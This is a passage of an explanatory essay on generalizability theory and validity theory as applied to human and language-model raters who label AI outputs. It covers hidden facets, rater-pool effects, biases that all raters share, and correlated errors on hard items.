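To see where the estimates come from, suppose five raters score the same 100 outputs, and an analysis of variance gives mean squares of 2.95 for outputs, 5.45 for raters and 0.45 for the remainder. The expected mean square for outputs is $\sigma^2_{or} + 5\sigma^2_o$, and for raters it is $\sigma^2_{or} + 100\sigma^2_r$. Solving these gives

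$$\sigma^2_o = \frac{2.95 - 0.45}{5} = 0.50 \qquad \sigma^2_r = \frac{5.45 - 0.45}{100} = 0.05 \qquad \sigma^2_{or} = 0.45$$

Half of the variance in single scores therefore comes from differences between outputs.

For a panel of $n$ raters, the theory offers two coefficients. The relative coefficient, which most authors simply call the generalizability coefficient, is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_o}{\sigma^2_o + \sigma^2_{or}/n}$$

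The absolute coefficient, or index of dependability, also counts differences in leniency as error:

$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_o}{\sigma^2_o + \sigma^2_r/n + \sigma^2_{or}/n}$$

| Raters per output | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The relative coefficient is the right one for ranking outputs when the same raters score all of them, because a lenient rater then raises every score equally and doesn't change the order. The absolute coefficient matters when a score has to meet a fixed threshold, such as 70 out of 100 for release. It also matters for ranking when different raters score different outputs, as often happens in large labelling projects. An output may then rank high because its raters were lenient, and the relative coefficient drops to the level of the absolute one.

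Teams can analyse yes/no labels in the same way by coding "correct" as 1 and "incorrect" as 0. More often they report Cohen's kappa, which, according to Stanford AIMS Lab, serves as a generalizability coefficient for raters.

### A pool effect that one pool can't reveal

All the raters so far came from a single pool. Suppose that 0.20 of the output variance of 0.50 comes from how this pool reacts to particular outputs. For example, its members may all be impressed by confident answers about medicine, while another pool would be suspicious of such answers. This 0.20 is an output-by-pool component, and only the remaining 0.30 would carry over to other pools.

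With $n_p$ pools and $n_r$ raters from each, the coefficient for generalizing to other pools is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_o}{\sigma^2_o + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{op}}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{or}}{n_p n_r}}$$

where $\sigma^2_o$ is now 0.30 and $\sigma^2_{op}$ is 0.20. Raters from the same pool share the output-by-pool effect, so hiring more of them doesn't shrink it. Only adding pools does.

| Panel | Generalizing to the same pool or pools | Generalizing to other pools |
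|---|---|---|
| 3 raters from one pool | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 9 raters from one pool | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited raters from one pool | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 rater from each of 3 pools | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 3 raters from each of 3 pools | 0.88 | 0.72 |

Three raters from three pools do better on the wider question than nine raters from one pool, with a third of the labels. They come close to the limit for raters from a single pool, however many there are, and adding a fourth rater from a fourth pool would exceed that limit, reaching 0.65. Recruiting and training several pools also costs money, so a study with fewer labels may not be cheaper.

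A team with only one pool would estimate an output variance of 0.50 and couldn't tell that 0.20 of it was specific to that pool. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". In that paper's example, many raters score students' essays, but all the students answer a single question, so the data can't separate how well students write in general from how well they write on that question. For anyone who cares about other questions, the analysis understates the error and overstates the coefficient.

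More data of the same kind doesn't help. Brennan describes testing organizations that point to high correlations between two raters in a long series of analyses, each with a different essay question. Each correlation has the same problem, so their average does too. A labelling company could make the same mistake if ten pools each labelled their own batch of outputs, every batch came out at 0.77, and the company took the ten figures as strong evidence that the labels don't depend on the pool. No two pools labelled the same output, so they might disagree about all of them.

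Estimating the pool effect takes at least two pools that score the same outputs, as when crowdworkers and experts label the same pairs. Scores from two raters in the same pool share the output variance and the output-by-pool variance, so their covariance is 0.50 and their correlation is 0.53. Scores from two raters in different pools share only the output variance, which lowers the covariance to 0.30 and the correlation to 0.32. The drop in correlation indicates a pool effect. Brennan notes that a smaller auxiliary study can supply this comparison, at least approximately, so a team doesn't have to duplicate all its labelling.

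### Fixed, random and hidden facets

A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand in for others that could have been used. It is fixed if every repetition of the study would use the same conditions and the conclusion applies only to them. A hidden facet has just one condition in the data, often because nobody considered that it could vary. It affects the calculations exactly as a fixed facet does, but a researcher who fixes a facet on purpose can limit the conclusion to the conditions used.

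The table lists some facets that labelling projects tend to leave at one setting, with guesses at which labels would change under another.

| Facet | Common setting | Outputs that another setting might affect |
|---|---|---|
| Rater pool | Crowdworkers from one platform | Answers with errors that only a specialist would notice |
| Instructions | "Mark the answer incorrect if the main claim is false" | Answers with a true main claim and false details |
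| Time limit | Ten minutes | Programs that fail only on unusual inputs |
| Interface | Raters read the code but can't run it | Code that looks right and crashes |
| Model's explanation | Raters see it | Wrong answers with persuasive explanations |

In each case the setting inflates the coefficient because it affects some outputs differently from others. If a ten-minute limit made raters slightly harsher on everything, it would change the average rating but not the variance between outputs. A limit that leads all the raters to overrate programs with rare bugs changes the differences between the outputs' ratings. Since all the raters work under the same limit, the analysis attributes those differences to the outputs.

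The size of the effect depends on the interaction between outputs and the facet. Brennan works through an invented study of writing proficiency, in which each student answers three essay questions and two raters score every answer. The variance between students is 0.25. The interaction between students and questions, averaged over three questions, is 0.05, and the other errors that affect ranking come to 0.04. An investigator who wants to generalize to other questions gets

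$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.05 + 0.04} = 0.74$$

A second investigator, who would always use the same three questions, moves the 0.05 from error to signal:

$$\frac{0.25 + 0.05}{0.25 + 0.05 + 0.04} = 0.88$$

Both figures describe the same scores. The second is higher because it supports a narrower claim. An investigator who reports it can't infer anything about how the students would do on new questions. Brennan observes that if a researcher fixed every facet, including raters, all the error would disappear by definition, though no real measurement is that precise.

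Automated judges make it especially easy to overlook a hidden facet, because a team can run the same judge on the same output as often as it likes. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) simulated a study in which three language models scored 120 short texts by learners of English, using four versions of the scoring instructions. Each combination of model and instructions scored every text five times. Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs was typically 0.93, which most readers would consider excellent. The coefficient for a single run was 0.74 when the universe included other models and other wordings of the instructions.

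In this simulation, adding models improved reliability more than repeating a judge did, and took fewer runs. Five runs of one combination raised the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while one run of each of three models raised it to 0.87. The data are artificial, so these figures depend on the variances Kishore chose and don't show how real models behave. The arithmetic is the same with real data, though, and a check on repeated runs never measures disagreement between models.

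Kishore's study had only three models, so the 95% interval for the variance in severity between models was wide, running from 0.020 to 4.136. A team that compares two or three rater pools should expect similar uncertainty about how much pools differ in leniency.

### An essay-scoring study with human and model raters

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) shows with real data how much a fixed facet can matter. Thirty American college students of Mandarin each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails, using tasks from an Advanced Placement exam. Two experienced exam raters and seven language models, ranging from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6.

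With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for the human raters and 0.71 for the models. These models are now old, so the gap is a poor guide to how current models would do. The human figure is a relative coefficient, which ignores that one rater was stricter than the other and that some tasks were harder. The absolute coefficient for the same design, calculated from the published variance components, is about 0.70.

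Song and colleagues calculated the ordinary correlation between raters for one rater and one task, first treating the task as fixed, as most reports of inter-rater reliability do, and then treating it as random.

| | Stories | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters, task fixed | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Human raters, task random | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Language models, task fixed | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Language models, task random | 0.39 | 0.29 |

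Raters agreed more about the emails than about the stories. But a student who wrote one good email often wrote a worse one for the other task, so agreement on a single email was weak evidence about the student. When reliability was estimated across tasks, the story scores were slightly more reliable than the email scores for the human raters and clearly more reliable for the models.

Whether the drop matters depends on the object of measurement. Someone who only wants to know how good one email is can treat the task as fixed, and 0.85 is the right figure. The same is true of a team labeling a single AI output. But a team that uses a handful of outputs to decide which of two systems writes better emails can't treat the task as fixed, because its conclusion has to hold for emails it hasn't collected.

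Adding raters didn't always raise the coefficient. For the emails, adding a second language model to a panel of one human and one model lowered it. Song and colleagues explain that all panel members had equal weight, so the second model increased the models' share of the average from a half to two thirds.

The study also has hidden facets, because both human raters had worked on this exam and used the College Board's scoring guidelines. The coefficient of 0.81 therefore covers other raters with that background and those guidelines. It might be quite different for, say, Mandarin speakers deciding whether they would be happy to receive the email. The estimates of how much raters vary are also rough, because there were only two human raters.

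### Kane's sampling model and the reliability-validity paradox

Psychometricians disagree about whether generalizability theory belongs to the study of reliability or of validity. In *Clarifying the Scope of Generalizability Theory for Multifaceted Assessment*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues quote Cronbach and co-authors, who wrote in 1972 that it "blurs the distinction between reliability and validity". Jackson and colleagues also reanalysed ratings of 214 managers and found that generalizability theory gave results comparable to those of confirmatory factor analysis, which researchers routinely use as evidence of validity. They conclude that both methods can address what they call structural validity, meaning whether ratings vary in the pattern that an assessment's designers intended. Testing this involves only the ratings, without any outside standard of who is a good manager.

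Michael Kane made the connection to validity explicit in *A Sampling Model for Validity* (1982). In Kane's model, an attribute is defined by a universe of observations, called the target universe. A person's writing ability, for instance, might be their average performance over all the kinds of writing, occasions and readers that people have in mind when they use the term. Any real test samples a small part of that universe. Reliability is how well scores generalize to the restricted universe that the test procedure covers, and validity is how well they generalize to the full target universe.

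Kane drew from this the paradox that standardizing a test can make its scores more reliable but less valid. Test designers give everyone the same questions and the same time limit to get consistent scores. Standardizing a facet removes its variation from the error, which raises reliability. But the scores then depend on the one condition the designers picked, and validity can fall if people or outputs would have ranked differently under other conditions.

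To illustrate this with the earlier example of rater pools, we treat all pools as the target universe and compare two panels of three raters. Each figure below is the squared correlation between the panel's average score and a universe score.

| | Three raters from one fixed pool | One rater from each of three randomly chosen pools |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: universe that the procedure covers | 0.77 | 0.58 |
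| Validity: universe of all pools | 0.46 | 0.58 |

A project manager who wanted a high reliability figure would switch from the panel on the right to the one on the left. This would raise the figure from 0.58 to 0.77 but make the labels a worse guide to what raters in general think.

Standardizing can still be worthwhile if it makes raters far more consistent, but in this example the residual variance would have to fall from 0.45 to 0.05 before three raters from one pool did as well as three from different pools. Fixing a facet that outputs don't interact with also does no harm. For example, every rater can have the same colour of "submit" button if the colour doesn't affect anyone's judgment of any output.

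Choosing the target universe is the harder problem in applying Kane's model to AI outputs. The choice can be natural for preference labels. If "helpful" means helpful to the people who use a product, the average judgment of those people under ordinary conditions is a reasonable definition, and a team can try to sample from it. But a program's correctness doesn't depend on what raters think on average. Suppose the universe contains time limits from five minutes to two hours, and most raters miss a bug unless they have an hour. The universe score, which is the average over that universe, then favours the wrong verdict. If a team gave everyone two hours, its labels would move away from the universe score and towards the truth, but under the sampling model this would be a loss of validity. Kane's later work treats generalization as just one step in a longer argument about what a score means.

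### Errors that every admissible rater shares

In generalizability theory, an error that every admissible rater makes is part of the universe score. How much harm this does depends on whether the error is the same for every output.

If every rater scores every output ten points too high, the relative and absolute coefficients don't change, and neither does the correlation between raters. The ranking of the outputs is still correct, and a team that discovers the error can fix the scores by subtracting ten points. If only some raters score too high, the rater variance rises and the absolute coefficient falls, which gives the team some sign of the error.

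An error that affects some outputs more than others is worse. If every rater overrates answers that cite sources, whether or not the sources exist, the error becomes part of $\nu_o$, the output's own effect, and counts as signal in both coefficients. This usually raises the coefficients, but it can lower them if the raters overrate the worst outputs, which brings the scores closer together.

A rater's constant tendency can cause errors on only some outputs. With yes/no labels, a rater who is a little too generous still rejects terrible outputs and approves excellent ones, but wrongly approves near misses. If all raters are equally generous, they approve the same near misses, so the false approval rate rises while agreement may stay high.

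Something similar can happen with preference labels if raters tend to choose the first answer they see. If the software shuffles each pair separately for each rater, this habit adds noise that averaging reduces. If it shuffles each pair once and shows everyone the same order, the habit favours the same answer for every rater, which creates a shared error that differs from pair to pair. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends randomizing the order and averaging, and also suggests swapping the order to see whether judges contradict themselves.

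Presentation order is a facet that a team can vary once someone has thought of it. No such remedy exists for an error that persists in every pool and under every condition that the team regards as acceptable. To continue the example, suppose that of the 0.30 in output variance that carries over to other pools, only 0.20 reflects the truth, and 0.10 is an error common to all pools and uncorrelated with the truth. The team's average from three raters in one pool then has these squared correlations:

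| Squared correlation with | Value | What the team needs to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from the same pool | 0.77 | Several raters from one pool |
| Average score from all pools | 0.46 | Several pools scoring the same outputs |
| True score | 0.31 | Reference answers |

Sampling many raters from many pools would raise the second figure to 1.00 but the third only to 0.67, because one-third of the variance in the universe scores is shared error.

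The simulated language models in Kishore's study make an error of this kind. Under every version of the instructions, they gave longer texts higher scores than the simulated human raters did. The average score over the three models and four wordings had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93, correlated at 0.88 with the average human score, and met all the usual benchmarks for agreement with human raters. Yet for each additional standard deviation of length, the models' scores exceeded the human scores by a further 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The G-study had therefore counted some differences in length as differences in quality.

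Kishore found the models' bias toward long texts by testing whether the gap between their scores and the simulated human scores grew with length. The test worked because the simulated humans didn't share the bias. If they had overrated long texts by the same amount, the gap would not have grown with length.

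## What it takes to show that a label measures correctness

If all available raters share a bias, comparing their labels won't reveal it, so a team needs other evidence that the labels measure correctness. In the 1950s, psychologists worked out what such evidence could look like, because they wanted to measure traits, such as anxiety, that had no answer key.

### Validating a measure without an answer key

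An employer who hires workers based on a block-stacking test can easily check the test by comparing their scores with their later output. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, deal with harder cases, in which no outcome or body of material fully defines the attribute of interest, which they call a construct. To show that a test measures a construct, an investigator has to derive predictions from what people believe about it and check whether those predictions hold.

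In their invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation fits the idea that the test measures proneness to anxiety, but perhaps it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. The investigator then finds that high scorers seem tense to their fraternity brothers and that patients with anxiety score higher than other people. Scores are also unrelated to social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition explanation.

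If raters are responding to correctness, the programs they approve should fail less often in use. Planting a bug in a program should lower its approval rate, and tidying its comments shouldn't raise it. The raters should also agree with one another, but they would also agree if they all just liked tidy comments.

Cronbach and Meehl warn against treating an expert's opinion as the truth by default. They imagine a test of "compulsive rigidity" that records whether patients count the dots in a drawing, and is checked against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as that. If the test and the psychiatrist agree, we learn only that they pick up some common factor, and the same is true when an automated judge agrees with human raters.

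### Agreement between unlike methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Both involve agreement between measurements of the same thing, but reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Agreement among three raters with the same instructions and the same ten minutes is close to the reliability end. If a rater reads the code and a script compares the code's results with trusted calendar software, agreement between the two is much closer to the validity end. Agreement between such different methods is called convergent evidence.

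Campbell and Fiske also ask for discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure doesn't correlate too highly with measures of other things. One of their examples is a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's character. Ratings of courtesy had a reliability of 0.82. They correlated at 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The test had a low reliability (0.28), but correcting for unreliability in both measures raises the 0.13 only to about 0.27. The children seem to have given classmates they liked high ratings on everything, a problem that can't be seen from the reliability of the courtesy ratings alone.

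A team can look for the same halo effect by asking raters to score accuracy and style separately. If a rater's accuracy scores correlate about as highly with their own style scores as with another rater's accuracy scores, the raters may hardly be distinguishing the two, or the better-written answers may really be more accurate. To rule out the second explanation, the team could have an editor polish the writing in half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so that style and accuracy are unrelated.

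The correlation between polish and rated accuracy then gives a minimum for the contamination. If the correlation is 0.40, at least 16% of the variance in the ratings (0.40 squared) comes from something other than accuracy. Cronbach and Meehl apply this argument to creativity tests.

Different methods can still share an error, for example if the calendar software has the same bug as the program. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out that several indicators may agree because they share an institutional bias or measurement convention. They conclude that agreement supports validity only if someone can explain why the indicators should measure the intended property.

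### Messick's two threats

By the 1990s, many psychometricians had stopped treating validity as a set of separate types. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argues that all the evidence bears on one question, whether people are justified in interpreting and using scores as they do. He names two major threats to validity.

One threat to validity is construct underrepresentation, where the assessment leaves out an important part of the construct. Raters who test a date program only on recent dates leave out part of what it means for the program to be correct. The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores also depend on something outside the construct, such as how confident an explanation sounds. This can make an item too easy, as when a wrong answer passes because it is well written, or too hard, as when a right answer fails because its English is clumsy.

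Neither threat necessarily reduces agreement. Messick describes irrelevant variance as "excess reliable variance", like the shared errors that a G-study counts as signal. Leaving out the difficult part of the construct can also raise agreement. Raters will agree more readily on a question about last Christmas than on whether 1900 was a leap year.

People can reasonably disagree about what is irrelevant. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. Clear writing similarly affects whether an answer is helpful but not whether it is correct. A team therefore has to write down what it wants to measure before it can call an influence on the labels a bias. Likewise, the date program has no bug if its specification covers only the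 years 2000 to 2099.

### The date program in Kane's chain of inferences

A team with a list of threats still has to decide what to check first. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposes writing out every step from a score to the conclusion or decision that someone bases on it, then testing the most doubtful steps. Kane suggests that researchers who skip this can report fast progress without knowing whether they are going in the right direction.

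Kane also cites Feldt and Brennan's explanation that researchers study reliability much more than validity because the mathematics of reliability is more rigorous, reliability can be calculated from the test data alone, and judging validity requires subjective decisions. These reasons also apply to agreement coefficients.

*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a guide for medical educators, divides the chain into four links. Here is how each one applies to the three raters who approved the date program.

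| Link | Assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from what a rater saw to the label | Raters followed the instructions and recorded what they found | Rater training, rules for borderline cases, records of the session |
| Generalization: from three labels to those of similar raters | Others in the pool would also approve the program after ten minutes | Agreement between raters, a generalizability study |
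| Extrapolation: from "looks correct in ten minutes" to "is correct" | Programs that survive a ten-minute check work on all the dates they should handle | Comparison with calendar software, planted bugs, long reviews by specialists |
| Decision: from "is correct" to releasing the program | Correctness is enough for this use, and the team can live with the remaining risk | Results after release, the cost of errors to users |

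**Scoring** fails if, for example, a rater notices an odd result for 1900, decides that nobody will need it and clicks "correct". Agreement is some evidence that scoring worked, since misclicks and lapses of attention usually produce disagreement. *Learning to diagnose collaboratively* (2020), a validation study of a simulation for medical students, counts agreement between raters as evidence for scoring, while Cook and Hatala list it under generalization. For the date program, it doesn't matter which is right, because scoring and generalization only establish what raters of this kind would conclude in ten minutes.

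Agreement between raters mainly supports **generalization**. Kane notes that people say "John got a 60 on the placement test" without adding the date, the room or the scorer's name, which assumes that none of these mattered. High agreement across many programs supports leaving out the raters' names. Three approvals of a single program are much weaker evidence, because if 30% of the pool would reject it, three raters picked at random would still all approve it 34% of the time.

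Agreement does not support **extrapolation**. If a thousand raters approved the program after trying only recent dates, the team could be almost certain that the next rater would approve it too, but it would have learned nothing about how the program handles 1900. The missing evidence would be easy to get in this case, though most outputs are harder to check. A script could pick two random dates between 1850 and 2049 and compare the program's count with that of calendar software. One pair would have about a 38% chance of exposing the bug, and ten pairs would have about a 99% chance.

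**The decision** depends on how people will use the program. A hotel could use it for bookings without triggering the bug, but an archive of family records would get wrong results every day. Even a true conclusion can lead to a bad decision. Cook and Hatala cite the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because false alarms lead to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient.

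Support for the four links can be uneven. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* (2026) evaluates a checklist for how well trainees prepare a surgical robot. Agreement between independent raters is the main evidence for generalization. Extrapolation has only partial support, including a modest correlation with an established measure of robotic skill. The link to decisions is the least developed, so the study supports using the checklist to give trainees feedback but not yet to accredit them. Teams that label AI outputs could also report their evidence for each link, and many would have little for extrapolation.

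### What the raters actually check

Extrapolation is easier to judge if we know what the raters did. Psychometricians call evidence of this kind response-process evidence. Messick suggests having test-takers think aloud, recording their eye movements and timing parts of the task. Cook and Hatala also include the thoughts and actions of raters. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, students do badly on a mathematics test, but watching them work reveals that many misread the questions, so their low scores no longer show that they are bad at mathematics.

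For the date program, a team could record which tests each rater ran. The three possible records below are all consistent with the same three approvals.

| What the raters did | What their agreement supports |
|---|---|
| All three ran two simple tests with dates from the past ten years | The program works on some recent dates |
| All three read the model's explanation and ran nothing | The explanation is convincing |
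| One tried century years, one compared 10,000 random pairs with calendar software, and one read the leap-year rule in the code | The program is very probably correct |

Percent agreement is 100 in each row. The approvals in the last row are stronger evidence of correctness because the checks were thorough and different from one another, so if one check missed a bug, the others would probably have caught it.

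Such records can show that a rater opened a source, but not that the rater understood it. Raters may also work harder when they know that someone will read their commands. The evaluators in the Remote Labor Index had to give written reasons, which are also response-process evidence. Written reasons are weaker evidence than a record of actions, because people can decide first and find reasons afterwards.

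### The dispute over what validity is

Messick and Kane hold that validity is a property of an interpretation or use of test scores, not of the test itself, and that an interpretation or use is valid to the degree that the evidence supports it. The main American testing standards take the same position. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes their definition of validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses".

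Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden rejected this in 2004. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, sets out their alternative. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Validity in this sense doesn't depend on evidence, so a test could be valid although nobody has studied it, or invalid despite many supporting correlations. Evidence matters for validation, their term for finding out whether a test is valid.

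Raters might agree because they all approve fluent answers. Fluent answers in the same batch might also usually be correct, because the better models write better and make fewer mistakes.

On Borsboom's view, the labels are not a valid measure of correctness, even though they correlate highly with it. Correctness exists, at least for programs and factual claims, but differences in correctness don't cause the differences in the labels. If someone replaced a correct date in a fluent answer with a wrong one, the raters would still approve the answer.

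Messick and Kane would first ask what the team wants to conclude from the labels. The labels may be good evidence that readers like these find an answer convincing, and a company could reasonably use them to predict which answers customers will accept. They are weak evidence that the answer is correct, because fluency explains the raters' agreement just as well. Using the labels to estimate how many answers in this batch are right might be defensible as long as fluency and correctness are correlated. That use would not be defensible for a new model whose answers are fluent whether or not they are right.

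So neither side would infer correctness from this agreement. They disagree about whether the labels can be valid for some other purpose. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that "validity" has been used for two incompatible concerns, what scores mean and whether a particular use of them is justified, and he would separate them.

For labels of correctness, the causal view has the practical advantage of suggesting an experiment. Researchers can change whether an answer is right, keep everything else the same, and see whether the labels change. But the causal view is less helpful when raters respond to both correctness and fluency, as most probably do. Under the definition taken literally, the labels are then valid, because correctness causes some of the variation in them. Messick's concept of irrelevant variance describes that situation better, because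 labels can contain more or less of it.

### Is agreement at least necessary?

The ceiling derived earlier, the square root of reliability, supports the claim that labels must be reliable to be valid. But it applies to the score that a team actually uses, which is often an average or some other combination of labels. That score can be excellent even when individual raters agree poorly.

Suppose that raters' scores correlate at only 0.20, which most teams would find alarming. By the formula for the relative coefficient, the average of 20 raters has a reliability of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80/20) = 0.83. If the raters have no shared error, that average correlates at 0.91 with the truth. In the earlier pool with shared error, two raters correlated at 0.80, but the average's correlation with the truth could not exceed 0.79, however many raters were added. The average from the noisier pool is therefore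 the better measure of the truth, though the team would need outside evidence to know that its raters' errors were independent.

Low agreement can also come from a sensible division of labour. Suppose that 30 of 100 programs are faulty: ten miscount dates, ten have security holes and ten ignore part of the specification. Three specialists each catch all the faults in their own area and approve everything else. Any two of them agree on 80 programs, slightly fewer than expected by chance, so kappa is −0.11. A majority vote would approve all 30 faulty programs, but a rule that rejects a program if any specialist rejects it gets all 100 right.

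Cronbach and Meehl argue that high correlations between the questions in a test support validity only if the theory of the trait predicts them, and that otherwise "high internal consistency may lower validity". If the manager of the three specialists retrained them until they agreed, all three might end up looking for the same kind of fault.

The final verdict still has to be reliable. If another panel of three specialists would reject a different set of programs, at least one panel is making mistakes. The team should therefore measure agreement between whole panels rather than between the members of one panel.

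### When experts set the standard

Another objection is that in some fields, such as judging how well an essay is argued or diagnosing psychiatric disorders, being correct just means that experts agree. This resembles operationalism, which Borsboom's *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* describes as the theory that a scientific concept is synonymous with the operations that measure it. If "well argued" just means that a panel of three professors approves, the panel can't be wrong about whether an essay is well argued.

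Even on that view, someone has to specify which experts count and how they should work. If the definition requires agreement among three professors who have an afternoon for the task, agreement among hurried crowdworkers doesn't satisfy it. The team still has to support the extrapolation link by showing that the crowdworkers' labels match those the professors would give.

Experts also probably don't use "true" to mean "what most raters agree on". Cronbach and Meehl point out that "compulsive rigidity" isn't supposed to mean "the impression a patient makes on psychiatrists". Their best example is temperature, which people could at first judge only by how hot things felt. People came to trust thermometers because observers agreed on the readings, melting points came out nearly the same every time, and physicists eventually explained why heat makes mercury expand. Today nobody would correct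 a thermometer by touch. If "hot" had meant "feels hot to most people", a thermometer could never have shown that most people were mistaken.

This history also answers a worry Hathcoat raises about standards in general. To sort good apples from bad by colour, we need to know that colour indicates quality, which seems to require another way of telling good apples from bad, and so on without end. It can be reasonable to start with experts' agreement, as long as we let later evidence overturn it.

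Experts' labels are most convincing when there is an independent reason to think that experts can see what they are labeling. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors can detect in photographs of the retina. Researchers judged an AI system against ophthalmologists' labels, which are a good standard because the disease has a clinical definition and leaves visible signs in the retina, and because several specialists graded the images.

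For some questions, though, a community's judgment determines the correct answer. A sentence is natural if native speakers generally find it natural, so agreement among a fair sample of them is direct evidence that it is. The same may be true of some preference labels. But the speakers still have to read the sentence properly. Many English speakers think "More people have been to Paris than I have" sounds fine until someone asks them what it means.

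## How raters come to make the same mistakes

Raters can make the same mistakes just because some items are harder than others, even if the raters never talk to one another and share no particular bias.

### Items that differ in difficulty

One way to make software safer is to have several programmers write the same program separately and let the programs vote on each result. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when this helps, and their model carries over directly to raters. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a rater picked at random from the pool mislabels item $x$. Two such raters who work separately both mislabel it with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all the items gives

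$$P(\text{both wrong}) = E[\theta^2] = (\text{mean of } \theta)^2 + \text{variance of } \theta$$

The first term is how often raters would be wrong together if their errors were independent. A variance can't be negative, so randomly chosen raters are wrong together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every item is equally hard.

Here are two pools whose raters each mislabel 10% of items.

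| | Every item has $\theta = 0.10$ | A tenth of items have $\theta = 0.91$, the rest 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Both raters wrong | 1% | 8.3% |
| Agreement | 82% | 96.6% |
| Share of agreed labels that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.6% |

In the second pool, when one rater makes a mistake, the item is probably one of the hard ones, so the other rater is also wrong 83% of the time. Their errors have a correlation of 0.81, although neither rater influences the other. Dawid and Skene's method doesn't suit this pool because it requires raters' errors to be independent given the true label, and these errors are independent only given the specific item.

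Hard items can cause shared mistakes even if they fool only a minority of people. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, no more than a tenth of the programmers get any one input wrong, and the average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough to bring the voting system's failure rate below one in a billion, but in the model it takes seventeen. In another example, there are inputs that more than half of the programmers get wrong, and a system of seven programs fails less often than a larger one.

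The formula describes the average pair from one pool. A particular pair may find different items hard, and so may raters from two different pools. If an item has difficulty $\theta_A$ for pool A and $\theta_B$ for pool B, a rater from A and a rater from B will both be wrong with probability $E[\theta_A \theta_B]$. Suppose each pool has the difficulties in the right-hand column above, but a different tenth of the items is hard for each. Then the two raters are both wrong on only 0.2% of items, which is less than if their errors were independent. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a follow-up to Eckhardt and Lee's work, similarly finds that programs fail together less often if their developers use different methods.

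So a second pool is useful to the extent that it finds different items hard, and that depends on why the items are hard.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification, under instructions not to discuss it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

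Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

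About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

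A common teacher doesn't explain the result either, since the shared faults analysed by then all involved programs from both universities. Experience didn't reliably prevent shared faults, as the most experienced real-time programmer's program had several in common with others. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

The experiment covered a single programming problem, and the students wrote programs rather than rating them, so it is only indirect evidence about raters. But a rater needs much the same knowledge to spot a fault as a programmer needs to avoid it, and usually has far less time than these students, who spent about 48 hours each on average.

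### Missing knowledge and too little time

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, attribute labelling errors to three sources, which are the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and passing noise such as tiredness. In one of their examples, two annotators repeatedly judge the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The one with medical knowledge is right every time, and the other never is.

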